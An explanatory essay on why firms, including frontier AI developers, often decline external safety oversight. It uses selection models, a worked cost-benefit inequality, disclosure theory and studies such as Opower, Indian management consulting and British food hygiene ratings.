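# Why firms do not voluntarily adopt external safety oversight of their products

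## What external safety oversight is and what it means to decline it

External safety oversight means that people whom a firm does not employ or direct examine the safety of its products or its decisions about safety. Laboratories that certify electric kettles do this, as do nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities. The law requires such oversight in some industries. Elsewhere, firms can adopt it voluntarily or decline it. Many decline, and sometimes these are the firms in which an outsider would find the most to fix.

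Internal safety teams do not count as external oversight, however good they are. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, all run their own tests before and after release, and much of the testing of AI models still happens inside the companies that build them (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). Employees know the product better than outsiders do, but they work for a firm that wants to release it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses aviation to show what can follow. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees act as its representatives, and Boeing came to certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure from management, and two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people.

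Mandatory government inspection also falls outside this definition, since compliance doesn't show whether a firm would have chosen to be inspected. The line between mandatory and voluntary is blurry, though. Cheit (1990), in *Setting Safety Standards*, found that many American standards labelled "voluntary" were coercive in practice. Cities wrote the standards of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private testing organisation, into their building codes. Gas utilities generally refused to install an appliance without a certificate from the gas industry's own laboratory, and large retailers put private safety standards into their purchase orders. A stove maker could legally skip the certificate, but might then find nobody to sell or connect its stoves. High participation is therefore weak evidence that makers welcomed scrutiny.

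### Forms of oversight, from least to most intrusive

Oversight becomes more intrusive as the outsider sees more, stays longer and gains more power over what the firm does next.

Certification against a standard is the mildest form of external oversight. A maker submits a product, a laboratory tests it against published requirements, and the maker may print a mark on it if it passes. The UL mark appears on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. For the European CE mark, makers of most goods test their products and declare conformity themselves, and only high-risk products need a design review by an accredited outside body. In both systems, the assessor sees the product but very little of the firm, and can miss a hazard that the standard omits.

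A one-off test can go beyond a checklist. In penetration testing, a firm hires specialists to attack its own computer network as real intruders would. They look for unexpected failures, combine small weaknesses into a serious one, and report what they found. But a single test covers the product only at one point in time, and the product may change soon afterward. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who see an AI model only in its final version, shortly before public release, miss whatever went wrong while the developer was already using earlier versions internally.

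In a recurring audit, the outsiders return, and they examine records and procedures as well as products. In financial auditing, the familiar model, accountants see confidential books, check the firm's public statements against them and judge whether its internal controls work. Audits vary greatly in depth. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes verification visits that the American chemical makers' trade association introduced in 1994. The visiting team checked whether a company had a documented plan for responding to a transport accident, but did not evaluate whether the plan would work.

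Resident inspectors work inside a firm and can watch decisions as people make them. Bank regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News) reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement to this one when it let in outside evaluators in October 2026. The comparison fits the evaluators' access better than their authority, because a bank cannot make its inspectors leave.

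The strongest form of external oversight is an outside body that can block a release. American drug makers have needed approval before sale since shortly after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in 1937. A firm could in principle grant such a veto by contract, without any law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that, in the spring of 2026, no institution could compel a leading developer of the most capable AI systems to change, delay or withdraw a product.

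Less intrusive oversight can be more effective. A laboratory that spends two days on a product and publishes the result could do more good than an inspector who sees everything but is not allowed to publish anything. Nash ranks industry codes from declaring a commitment, to setting policies and targets, to auditing performance, and she ranks publishing the results above auditing.

### Degrees of refusal

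Firms seldom decline oversight by explicitly refusing it. Some leave the organization that asks for it. According to Nash, several chemical companies reportedly resigned from their association when it pressed them to do more. Other firms never join an oversight programme. The American textile makers' association left its environmental programme optional, and about a third of members took part, mostly suppliers of clothing brands that had their own codes of conduct.

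A firm can also accept oversight and still control much of it. Brundage and colleagues write that developers of advanced AI usually admit outside assessors under individually negotiated contracts, and can heavily influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Developers' promises of outside review can leave them similar discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of developers' published safety policies, found firm commitments to outside compliance reviews at Anthropic and at G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Others promised audits "as deemed appropriate", or audits of security alone. The word "direct" in the definition matters here. When OpenAI announced outside assessors in November 2026, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that the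 company could in many cases approve individual members of the assessment team and choose which staff they spoke to. Such an examination is still external, but less so than one whose scope the examiner sets.

A missing audit also does not prove that a firm refused one, since some firms may never have been offered one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field of specialised AI safety assessment has a few hundred full-time staff, who have to choose which systems to examine.

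### Gain to the public, to the owners and to the managers

To say that a firm "would gain" from oversight leaves open who does the gaining.

The public gains when an inspector catches a fault before it hurts someone. The measure of this gain is harm averted, which is the expected harm to others that oversight of a given firm would prevent. Oversight affects owners through sales, costs, delay and liability, and the net effect is the firm's private gain. Managers also have personal stakes, such as a bonus tied to a launch date, their reputation, or the freedom to make decisions without an outsider present.

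The explanation for a firm's refusal depends on whether oversight would benefit its owners or only other people. Suppose oversight of a solvent factory would spare the neighbours much illness but bring the owners only costs. A profit-seeking firm will refuse, and its motive is clear. Now suppose the owners would benefit too. Brundage and colleagues list several ways an AI company might: it finds faults before they become expensive incidents, wins over cautious business customers and government agencies, and has evidence of reasonable care if someone sues. Refusal is then harder to explain. Either the owners misjudge their interests, or they do not get the benefits because customers cannot tell a good audit from a bad one, or someone else is deciding. If the decision belongs to a manager whom the audit would harm, refusal serves that manager's interests, and the failure lies in how the owners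 supervise their managers.

Much disagreement about whether refusal is "irrational" arises because people switch between these meanings. A study can show that oversight would greatly benefit the public without showing that the firm gave up profit by refusing it.

### Why the gains of a firm that declines are hard to see

The claim that decliners "would gain most" is about what would have happened if they had adopted oversight. Each firm has one level of expected harm with oversight and another without it, and the harm averted is the difference between them. We can observe only the level that results from the firm's actual choice.

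Comparing firms that adopt oversight with firms that decline it does not fill the gap, because of self-selection. Firms choose whether to adopt, so the two groups differ before any inspection. In an invented example, four makers of child car seats sell equal numbers of seats, and an independent laboratory offers them crash tests and advice on repairing any fault it finds. The figures are expected injuries per year.

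| Maker | Without the tests | With the tests | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Birch | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Cedar | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Dogwood | 40 | 38 | 2 |

A crash test would immediately expose the weak buckle on Cedar's seats, but it would not reveal that most of Dogwood's injuries happen because parents misread the fitting instructions.

Suppose Ash and Birch sign up, expecting good results that they can advertise, while Cedar and Dogwood stay away. This is favourable selection: safer firms are likelier to adopt oversight than riskier ones. Someone who looked only at the injury figures would see an average of 9 among adopters and 40 among decliners, and might credit the tests with the whole difference of 31. In fact

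observed difference (31) = effect of the tests on adopters (2) + difference that existed beforehand (29).

Ash and Birch would have averaged 11 injuries without tests, against 40 for the other two. The comparison also leaves out the number that matters most for policy, the 25 injuries a year that tests would have prevented at Cedar.

Change one rule, so that makers may print the laboratory's badge on the box from the day they enrol. Cedar and Dogwood, whose names are poor, now enrol for the badge. Ash and Birch already have parents' trust and don't bother. This is adverse selection: riskier firms are likelier to join a programme than safer ones, often to borrow its good name. Adopters now average 26.5 injuries and decliners 11. The tests look harmful, although they prevent 27 injuries a year. Something similar may have happened in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose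 members had worse environmental records than non-members in a 1999 study that one of its researchers recounts in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

(The term "adverse selection" comes from insurance, where the people likeliest to claim are often the keenest to buy. Brundage and colleagues use it for a different problem, a market in which careful AI developers pay for safety while careless ones make the same claims for less.)

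Cedar's absence in the first version is an instance of reverse selection on gains, meaning that the firms in which oversight would avert the most harm are the least likely to adopt it. Dogwood is in the example to distinguish this from favourable selection, which is easy to confuse with it. If only Dogwood had stayed out, the adopters would still have been safer on average than the decliner, but oversight of Dogwood would have prevented only 2 injuries. So evidence that risky firms decline oversight does not show that it would have helped them. To show that, a researcher needs a way to estimate the missing figure, such as inspections that a regulator assigns at random or a new law that requires the decliners to accept oversight.

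### Frontier AI developers and outside evaluators

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models, of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, at or near the most capable level. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of ability tests is no more than a year behind the best. They include companies that substantially extend an existing model, but not the many that only build products on top of one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are clear members, though a company can leave the group if it stops improving its models. Legal rules more often use thresholds of computing power or spending, which are easier to administer but track ability less well. The risks that concern assessors include criminal misuse of a model for purposes such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, unintended harmful behaviour, theft of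 the model itself, and damage to users, such as emotional dependence. Much of that harm would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer.

An outside evaluator of an AI model tries to establish what the model can do, what it tends to do when left to itself, and whether its safeguards hold. The evaluator scores the model on tasks in areas such as biology or computer intrusion, observes whether it deceives in situations where it might, and tries to get past its safeguards. Evaluators report their findings but do not license the product. In late 2025 most evaluators still had only the same access as ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues, but some see much more. When METR, a nonprofit that specialises in this work, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Apollo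 Research, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), proposes basing evaluations on the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify.

### Rival explanations of refusal

The simplest explanation is that the firm bears the cost of oversight, while the harm from its products falls on other people. Customers may also not notice when a firm stays silent, so it loses nothing by doing so. Written findings can turn up later in a lawsuit or a regulator's file, and outsiders might leak trade secrets. Reuters's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* attributes this fear of leaks to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Managers and founders may be protecting their own control. A firm that submits to scrutiny can lose ground to rivals that skip it, and where the public judges an industry as a whole, each firm is tempted to leave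 the work of protecting the industry's reputation to the others. Some obstacles are practical. OpenAI told NPR, the American public radio network, that no standards yet exist for evaluators who work inside an AI company, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The firm may also be right to refuse, because oversight could cost more than it is worth, even counting the benefit to the public. Audits take more money and time as they go deeper, and Brundage and colleagues accept that small companies unable to afford them might give up on launching products. Audits can also achieve little. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron for $25 million while earning $27 million from it as a consultant, and Enron still collapsed in scandal. Even an honest and competent audit can be the wrong kind, as a crash test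 would be for Dogwood.

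## When the firm's gain and the public's gain diverge

Suppose a firm is about to sell a product that may have a serious hidden defect, and an outside examiner offers to look for it. Whether the firm profits by accepting depends on seven quantities:

- R is the sales premium, the extra money the firm earns because an outsider examined the product. Its size depends on what buyers infer from the firm's choice.
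- c is the examiner's fee.
- p is the probability that the product has a serious hidden defect.
- d is the probability that the examiner finds the defect if it exists.
- H is the harm to other people if the defect stays in the product.
- λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the share of that harm the firm would pay for, for instance in compensation to victims.
- L is what a finding costs the firm, for example in repairs, delay and legal trouble.

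If the firm declines, it expects to pay λpH for harm to others. If it accepts, the examiner finds a defect with probability pd. Assume that the firm then repairs it. The finding saves the firm λH in compensation but costs it L. So the firm adopts oversight if

R + λpdH − c − pdL > 0.

The left-hand side of the inequality is the firm's private gain. The harm averted is pdH, but the firm counts only the fraction λ of it. The rest would have fallen on people the firm never compensates, perhaps because they can't trace their injuries to the product or because the firm would go bankrupt before paying them all. The inequality leaves out what managers personally stand to lose.

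### A worked example

In this example, R = 3, c = 1, d = 0.5, H = 100, λ = 0.1 and L = 30. The numbers are invented, and one unit might be a million dollars. Three firms differ only in p, which is 0.02 for the low-risk firm, 0.10 for the medium-risk firm and 0.30 for the high-risk firm. We assume for now that each firm knows its own p.

The high-risk firm would earn 3 in extra sales and save 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.5 × 100 = 1.5 in expected compensation. It would also pay a fee of 1 and an expected 0.30 × 0.5 × 30 = 4.5 for findings. It would be 1.0 worse off, so it declines. The other two firms would gain, so they accept. The last two columns of the table show the results if λ rises to 0.4, with and without the sales premium.

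| Firm | Harm averted | Private gain (λ = 0.1, R = 3) | Private gain (λ = 0.4, R = 3) | Private gain (λ = 0.4, R = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 1 | 1.8 | 2.1 | −0.9 |
| Medium-risk | 5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| High-risk | 15 | −1.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

When λ is 0.1, oversight could avert 21 units of harm across the three firms, but 15 of those units are at the high-risk firm, which declines oversight. This is reverse selection on gains, and it doesn't require anyone to make a mistake, since the high-risk firm is right that oversight would cost it money.

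### What decides which firms opt in

Rearranging the inequality makes the sorting easier to see:

private gain = (R − c) + pd(λH − L).

The first bracket is the same for all three firms, which differ only in pd, the chance that the examiner finds a defect. A finding is worth λH − L to the firm. When λ is 0.1, a finding saves the firm 10 and costs it 30, so the firm would rather nobody found the defect. The more likely a defect is, the more the firm expects to lose from an examination. Each extra unit of harm that oversight would avert makes the firm 0.2 worse off.

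At λ = 0.4, a finding saves the firm 40 and costs it 30, so the firm is better off knowing about a defect. All three firms adopt the examination, and the high-risk firm gains most. If the sales premium also disappears, the only reason left to pay for an examination is the chance of catching an expensive defect. That chance is large enough only for the high-risk firm, so the other two decline.

The sign of λH − L therefore determines whether riskier firms gain less or more from adopting than safer ones, but it does not alone determine whether any firm stays out. At λ = 0.2, a finding is still a net loss to the firm and riskier firms still gain less, but the premium is large enough that even the high-risk firm gains 0.5 and adopts. Predicting which firms adopt requires knowing both what a finding is worth to the firm and how far the premium exceeds the fee.

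Making a voluntary examination more thorough can reduce the harm it prevents, because the firms with the most defects to find stop volunteering. If λ is again 0.1 but the examiner finds only 30% of defects instead of 50%, a finding is less likely, so the high-risk firm's private gain rises from −1.0 to 0.2 and it signs up. The weaker examination averts 12.6 units of harm across three firms, whereas the stronger one averted 6 across two. This result is fragile, since the high-risk firm would leave again if customers paid even 0.3 less for a weaker examination. A dangerous firm whose defects the examiner is bad at finding can also join at little risk and collect the premium.

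### When oversight costs more than it saves

In this example, examining the low-risk firm is a net loss to society. It costs the fee of 1 plus an expected 0.3 in repairs and delay, and it averts harm worth 1. (The sales premium cancels out because customers pay what the firm receives.) If some of L is a fine, the social cost is lower, because a fine moves money from the firm to the state without using up resources. But the cost is still at least the fee of 1, so examining this firm could at best break even.

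For the medium-risk firm, the examination costs 2.5 and averts harm of 5. For the high-risk firm, it costs 5.5 and averts harm of 15. When adoption is voluntary, the low-risk firm buys an examination that costs more than the harm it averts, because it earns a premium for doing so, and the high-risk firm avoids one that would be worth nearly three times its cost. Forcing all three firms to accept examination would be much better than leaving the choice to them. Forcing only the riskier two would be slightly better still, if a regulator could tell which they were.

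If the fee were 12 instead of 1, overseeing even the high-risk firm would cost 16.5 and avert 15 in harm, so society would be better off without it.

### What studies of volunteers measure

Researchers usually estimate the benefit of oversight by studying firms that accepted it. In the example with λ = 0.1, oversight averts an average of 3 units of harm per adopter, compared with 15 at the firm that declined and an average of 7 across all three firms. A researcher who applied the adopters' average to all three would expect a mandate to avert 9 units in total, when it would avert 21.

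A randomised trial does not solve this problem if only volunteers take part. Suppose many firms apply and the examiner chooses among them by lottery. Comparing winners with losers gives a sound estimate of what oversight does for applicants. But firms like the high-risk one never applied, so the trial contains no information about them.

Evidence from volunteers can also overstate the effect of a mandate. With λ = 0.4 and no sales premium, only the high-risk firm volunteers, so a study of volunteers would report 15 units per firm when the average across all firms is 7. Anyone using such evidence to predict the effect of a mandate therefore needs to ask why those firms volunteered.

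### The Roy model and selection on gains

Economists have studied this kind of sorting since A. D. Roy's 1951 article on the distribution of earnings. Roy imagined workers who choose between fishing and hunting. He asked who chooses which activity and what those choices imply for that distribution (Autor, 2026, *Comparative Advantage*, lecture slides). The answers depend on how skill at each activity varies across people, how skill turns into pay, and whether good hunters also tend to be good fishers.

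In the simplest version, workers fish if they would earn more from fishing than from hunting. The average earnings of people who fish are a poor guide to what a hunter would earn by switching, because the hunters are the people who expected to do worse at fishing. Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, showed that under Roy's original assumptions about skill, earnings are less unequal when workers choose their jobs than when jobs are assigned at random. Like the car-seat example, the model illustrates that a correlation need not show cause and effect (Hotz 2011, *The Roy Model of Self-Selection*).

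In Roy's model, the workers who choose an activity are those who benefit most from it. Economists call this selection on gains. It is almost automatic when the person choosing also receives the benefit. With safety oversight, the firm chooses but other people receive most of the benefit. Firms still select on their own gains, but those gains may fall as the public's rise.

The term "reverse selection on gains" comes from research on child care, where the person choosing and the person benefiting are also different. *Who Benefits from Universal Child Care?* (Cornelissen, Dustmann and colleagues, 2018) examines a German reform of the 1990s that entitled every child to a heavily subsidised half-day place from the age of three. Municipalities added places at different times, so a child's chance of getting one depended on where and when they were born. The study compares these children using results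 from medical examinations that all children take before starting school. The share of children who started at three rose from 41% to 67% as the programme expanded.

The children least likely to attend child care early benefited most from it. Children of immigrant ancestry, for example, enrolled less often than other children but gained more in readiness for school. The estimated effect was strongly positive for children who did not attend early, lower for the average child, and negative for those who did. This was mainly because the children who stayed at home were doing worse there. Child care brought different children to a similar level, so those who started furthest behind had the most to gain. A safety examination could work in the same way if it brought careless and careful firms up to a similar standard.

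Cornelissen and colleagues suggest that parents chose partly for their own reasons. Well-educated mothers often wanted child care so that they could work, even though their children would have done well at home. Disadvantaged families faced higher relative costs, and may have distrusted public child care or underestimated its benefits. Child care centres also chose whom to admit when places were short, and their rules may have favoured working mothers. Cornelissen and colleagues contrast this pattern with studies of college attendance, which typically find that the students who enrol are those who gain most from it. Parents presumably care more about their children than firms care about strangers, so the child care result makes reverse selection in safety oversight plausible, though it does not show that it happens.

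### A case where the volunteers benefited most

Among American electricity companies, the bias was in the opposite direction. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) studied a programme run by Opower, a company that mails households energy-saving tips and a comparison of their electricity use with their neighbours'. By early 2013, Opower had run 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households at 58 utilities. Few other programmes have so many trials of nearly the same treatment, and the large number let Allcott check whether early results predicted later ones.

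Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average electricity saving at the next 101, adjusting for differences in the households' characteristics. Households at the later sites actually saved an average of 1.26% of their electricity use. The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, or about a third to a half of the true average. In a national programme, that error would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

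The early utilities tended to serve richer and more environmentally minded customers, who encouraged them to adopt conservation programmes and also responded more to the letters. This largely explains why the letters worked better at the utilities that adopted them early. Profit-making utilities mostly joined later, and their customers responded less. Many utilities also began with their heaviest users, who had the most electricity to save, but this was the only step deliberately aimed at larger savings. According to Opower's co-founder, neither the company nor the early utilities had much idea where the letters would work best.

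Allcott also points out that the bias could reverse, because an organisation willing to try new programmes may already run several good ones, so that one more adds little. A firm that invites safety examiners might similarly have found most of its defects already. The two settings also differ in what the firm risks by volunteering. A letter about electricity use cannot reveal anything discreditable about the utility that sends it, so L is close to zero. A safety examiner may well find a defect, and the prospect of that drives away the high-risk firm in the worked example. Opower's history is therefore good evidence that volunteers can mislead researchers, but weak evidence about the direction of the bias among volunteers for safety oversight.

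Allcott's remedies do apply here. Researchers can make an extra effort to recruit reluctant participants, or choose sites at random from the whole population they want to learn about. In the Opower data, a fairly small random sample of sites predicted the overall average better than a larger group of early volunteers.

### When firms do not know what they would gain

So far we have assumed that each firm knows its own p and calculates correctly, but real firms may know much less. The best evidence comes from a field experiment in Indian textile factories, where owners had neglected management practices that would have made them money.

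Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, gave free management consulting to a randomly chosen group of plants and compared them with others. According to the working-paper version (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011), a large international consulting firm telephoned 66 textile firms near Mumbai, each with 100 to 1,000 employees, and offered them consulting paid for by Stanford University and the World Bank. Thirty-four firms expressed interest and 17 agreed to take part. Those 17 firms owned 28 plants, of which the researchers selected 14 for treatment and 6 as controls.

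Consultants spent a month at every treatment and control plant, diagnosing problems and recommending changes. They stayed another four months at the treatment plants to help managers introduce 38 standard practices, such as maintaining machines regularly, labelling yarn stocks and analysing defects every day. Before the consultants arrived, 93% of treatment plants recorded quality defects, but only 29% monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard plan for acting on what they recorded.

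The treatment plants went from using 26% of the practices to 63%, while control plants, which had only the diagnosis, increased their use by 12 percentage points. In the published results, productivity at the treatment plants rose by 17% within a year. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* that defects fell by about half, output rose by 9.4%, and annual profit rose by an estimated $325,000 per plant. Bloom and colleagues estimated that the consulting would have cost firms about $250,000 at market rates, so on these figures it would have paid for itself within a year. Owners also copied the new practices to their other plants, which suggests they believed in the results.

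Owners had apparently not adopted common practices earlier, such as measuring defects or machine downtime, because they did not believe that the change would raise profits. Many said their quality was already as good as that of other local firms. Owners often did not know that less common practices existed, such as daily factory meetings and written operating procedures. Obstacles to starting and expanding firms limited competition, so badly run firms could survive without correcting these mistakes. The evidence on owners' reasons, which J-PAL calls speculative, is weaker than the evidence on profits, because the researchers assigned the consulting at random but had to infer the reasons from interviews and observation.

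The 49 firms that turned down the free offer mainly said that they did not need help with management, or that the programme would take too much of senior managers' time, about a day a week. The researchers also suspected that many large Indian firms do not want outsiders in their plants because they are breaking tax, labour or safety rules. L in the inequality can therefore be large even when the visitors come as helpers, charge nothing and have no power to punish. The researchers chose a prestigious consulting firm and an intensive programme partly so that firms would think the benefit worth the risk.

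On the available measures, however, the firms that refused resembled those that accepted, with similar assets and almost identical management scores. That counts against the idea that the worst-run firms simply stay away, though the sample was small and the comparison did not cover whether firms had broken rules. There was a hint of reverse selection among the participants, since the consultants reported that plants with the most uncooperative managers changed least. Bloom and colleagues noted that if those plants also had the most to gain, the study would understate the benefit of better management for the average plant.

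The experiment shows that a firm's refusal of safety oversight does not prove that accepting it would have cost the firm money, because owners can be wrong about their own operations for years, even when the factory has the evidence on paper. But the experiment does not show that safety oversight would be profitable. One of the 38 practices was keeping the factory floor tidy to reduce accidents, yet the main results concern output, quality and profit, not injuries. The consultants also worked to improve the owners' business, and the owners kept the profits, whereas much of the benefit of safety oversight would go to other people, and an examiner may report to someone other than the owner.

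A firm's ignorance of its own risk can also lead it to decline or accept oversight, depending on what a finding is worth to the firm. Suppose the high-risk firm believes its p is 0.02 when it is really 0.30. With λ at 0.4 and no sales premium, it expects to lose 0.9 from oversight and declines, although it would actually gain 0.5. This resembles the Indian case, and telling the firm the truth would change its mind. With λ at 0.1 and a premium of 3, the same false belief makes it expect to gain 1.8. It accepts oversight and loses 1.0, while the public is spared 15 units of harm. Warning the firm of the true risk beforehand would have made it refuse.

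## Why silence often goes unpunished

The sales premium R in the adoption inequality depends on what buyers assume about a firm that shows them no outside examination. If they assume the worst, a firm that declines examination loses customers, and even a risky firm may do better by accepting it. If they assume nothing in particular, the firm loses little by declining.

According to an argument economists call unraveling, buyers should assume the worst about a firm that stays silent, so all but the worst firms disclose. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, present versions of this argument. If it held everywhere, nobody would need a law to make firms reveal how safe their products are.

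### The argument, with hygiene scores

Suppose a street has six restaurants, and an inspector has given them hygiene scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each owner knows their restaurant's score and can choose whether to post it in the window. Customers prefer cleaner restaurants but can't see into the kitchens.

If no restaurant displays its score, customers can only assume the average, which is 2.5. The restaurants with a 3, 4 or 5 would look better if they displayed their scores, so they do. The remaining scores are 0, 1 and 2, which average 1. Once customers realise this, they assume that any restaurant not displaying a score has a 1, so the restaurant with a 2 displays its score. The last two average 0.5, so the restaurant with a 1 displays its score as well. Only the restaurant with a 0 still displays nothing, so customers can infer its score.

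The owners don't have to be honest or public-spirited, because each discloses to avoid being mistaken for someone worse. The same reasoning would apply to safety oversight if an examination were cheap and open to every firm. Buyers would treat a refusal like a failed examination, so a dangerous firm would gain nothing by refusing.

The argument needs several conditions, however:

- Displaying a score costs nothing.
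- Every firm has a score, and customers know that it has one.
- Firms can't display a false score.
- Customers notice when a score is missing and work out what that implies.
- Customers care about whatever the score measures.

Safety often fails the last condition because the buyer is not always the person at risk. Diners can get food poisoning themselves, but the buyer of a chemical may live far from the plant that makes it and have little reason to punish the maker for keeping quiet about leaks.

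### Costs and innocent excuses

Boyan Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) analyze what happens when disclosure is costly. Verrecchia considered costs such as giving useful information to competitors.

Suppose displaying a hygiene score costs a restaurant as much as 1.2 points of hygiene would earn it. If no restaurant displays its score, customers assume each one has the average, 2.5. The restaurants with a 5 and a 4 gain from displaying, because they are left with 3.8 and 2.8 after the cost. The average of the others then falls to 1.5, so the restaurant with a 3 displays too, since it keeps 1.8. That leaves the restaurants with 0, 1 and 2, whose average is 1. The restaurant with a 2 would keep only 0.8 if it displayed, so it stays silent, as do the other two.

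Customers in this version correctly treat a bare window as a 1, which is still better than the worst restaurant deserves. As the cost of displaying a sticker rises, better restaurants join the silent group, and customers have less reason to hold silence against any of them. At a cost of 3 points nobody displays, and customers learn nothing from a bare window. A sticker is cheap, but a safety audit takes a fee and considerable staff time, so a buyer who sees no audit should often conclude only that the firm didn't think it was worth the money.

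In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye considered a different obstacle, that outsiders may not know whether a firm has anything to disclose. If the street also has three uninspected restaurants that are as clean as the others on average, customers who could identify them would rate them 2.5. The restaurants graded 3, 4 and 5 still display their grades. The silent group now consists of the three uninspected restaurants and those graded 0, 1 and 2, and it averages 1.75. The restaurant with a 2 then displays its grade, which lowers the average to 1.7. The restaurants with a 0 and a 1 stay silent because customers can't tell them from the uninspected ones and so take them for a 1.7.

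Firms without a safety audit can offer a similar excuse where assessors are scarce, as they are in AI. The excuse is weaker than in Dye's model, though, because his firms can't obtain the missing information. A firm that could have ordered an audit chose not to know, and a well-informed buyer would hold that against it. Experiments can test whether buyers are that well informed, or think about the matter at all.

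### How people read silence in experiments

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unraveling with a simple two-player laboratory game. The sender chose whether to reveal private information, and the receiver then had to act with or without it. The researchers also asked the players what they believed, to check whether senders were guessing correctly about receivers.

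Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who kept quiet, so unraveling was incomplete. How much a sender withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act. Those expectations were accurate on average, so withholding bad news was a sound decision given how lenient receivers were. Receivers also acted in line with their own beliefs, but their beliefs about silent senders were too favorable.

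Suppose half the customers on the street of six restaurants are trusting and always assume that a restaurant that doesn't display its score has a 2.5, while the other half are suspicious and reason perfectly. Once the restaurants with scores of 2 and above have displayed them, the suspicious customers put the remaining restaurants at 0.5, and the trusting customers still put them at 2.5. The average estimate is 1.5, so the restaurant with a 1 has no reason to display its score. If all the customers were trusting, the restaurant with a 2 would not display its score either.

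The finding by Jin and colleagues that receivers were too trusting is limited to cases without repeated feedback. Someone who eats lunch at the same café every day might learn what a bare window means. But serious safety defects are rarer than bad meals, and most buyers of a defective product never find out about the defect, so they have few chances to learn what a firm's silence means. A VoxEU column concludes that policymakers should help customers understand this.

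Feedback doesn't always help much, either. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people recruited online to make 30 decisions each about whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and after every round they learned whether the answer was right. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, which the researchers call "lemons" after the economists' term for goods with hidden faults, were right 15% of the time. From earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

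Each participant faced a market of ten systems, of which three, six or nine were lemons. With nine lemons, a system picked at random is right only 22.5% of the time, so people should have stopped using the market. Yet those who saw no information about the systems, or only an accuracy figure, delegated about a third of their decisions. With three lemons they delegated 60%, although nearly everyone would have done better by delegating more. Participants who saw no information overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their guesses hardly improved over time.

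Some groups could see a partial label giving each system's test accuracy, which was high for all the good systems and a third of the lemons. A low figure therefore always meant a lemon, but a high one could mean either. People who saw the figure delegated about as often as those who didn't, but they picked better systems. Over ten rounds, they got roughly one more answer right when there were three lemons and slightly less than one more when there were six. With nine lemons, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Even the group that could see exactly which system was good used it for only 58% of their decisions.

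This experiment tests an assumption behind unraveling, that buyers have a reasonable idea of how good unlabeled goods are. The participants didn't. They overestimated these goods in a bad market, which would help silent sellers, and underestimated them in a good one, which would hurt those sellers. The experiment doesn't test unraveling itself, because the researchers decided what the labels showed and participants never had to interpret a seller's choice to stay silent. The stakes were also about ten pence a decision, and a hospital buying a diagnostic system would presumably examine it more carefully.

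Real sellers can also disclose selectively. Erlei and colleagues point out that AI suppliers can advertise the tests on which their systems do well and say little about limitations or safety risks. A buyer who sees several impressive results may not notice that another is missing.

### Hygiene ratings in the window

The British food hygiene scheme is a real example similar to the street of restaurants. Local authority officers inspect food outlets in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and rate them from 0 (urgent improvement is necessary) to 5 ("very good"). The law has required outlets to display their rating since 2013 in Wales and since 2016 in Northern Ireland, but display is voluntary in England.

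Officers inspect English outlets whether or not they display their results in the window, and anyone can look up a result on the scheme's website. The owner decides only whether to tell people at the door. The scheme therefore separates disclosure from oversight. An owner's reluctance to display a result can't come from the cost of an inspection or from fear of what the inspector might find, because the inspection has already happened.

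Each year the Food Standards Agency, which runs the scheme with local authorities, sends people posing as customers to check which outlets display a sticker. In autumn 2025 they visited 1,336 outlets and found a sticker at 70% of those in England, 92% in Northern Ireland and 95% in Wales. The previous year's figures, in the agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme Audit of Display and Business Survey*, were almost the same, at 72%, 90% and 94%. In England, display depended heavily on the score.

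| Rating (England, 2025) | Outlets visited | Share with a sticker on show |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 303 | 81% |
| 4 | 88 | 51% |
| 3 | 37 | 29% |
| 0 to 2 | 20 | 5% (one outlet) |

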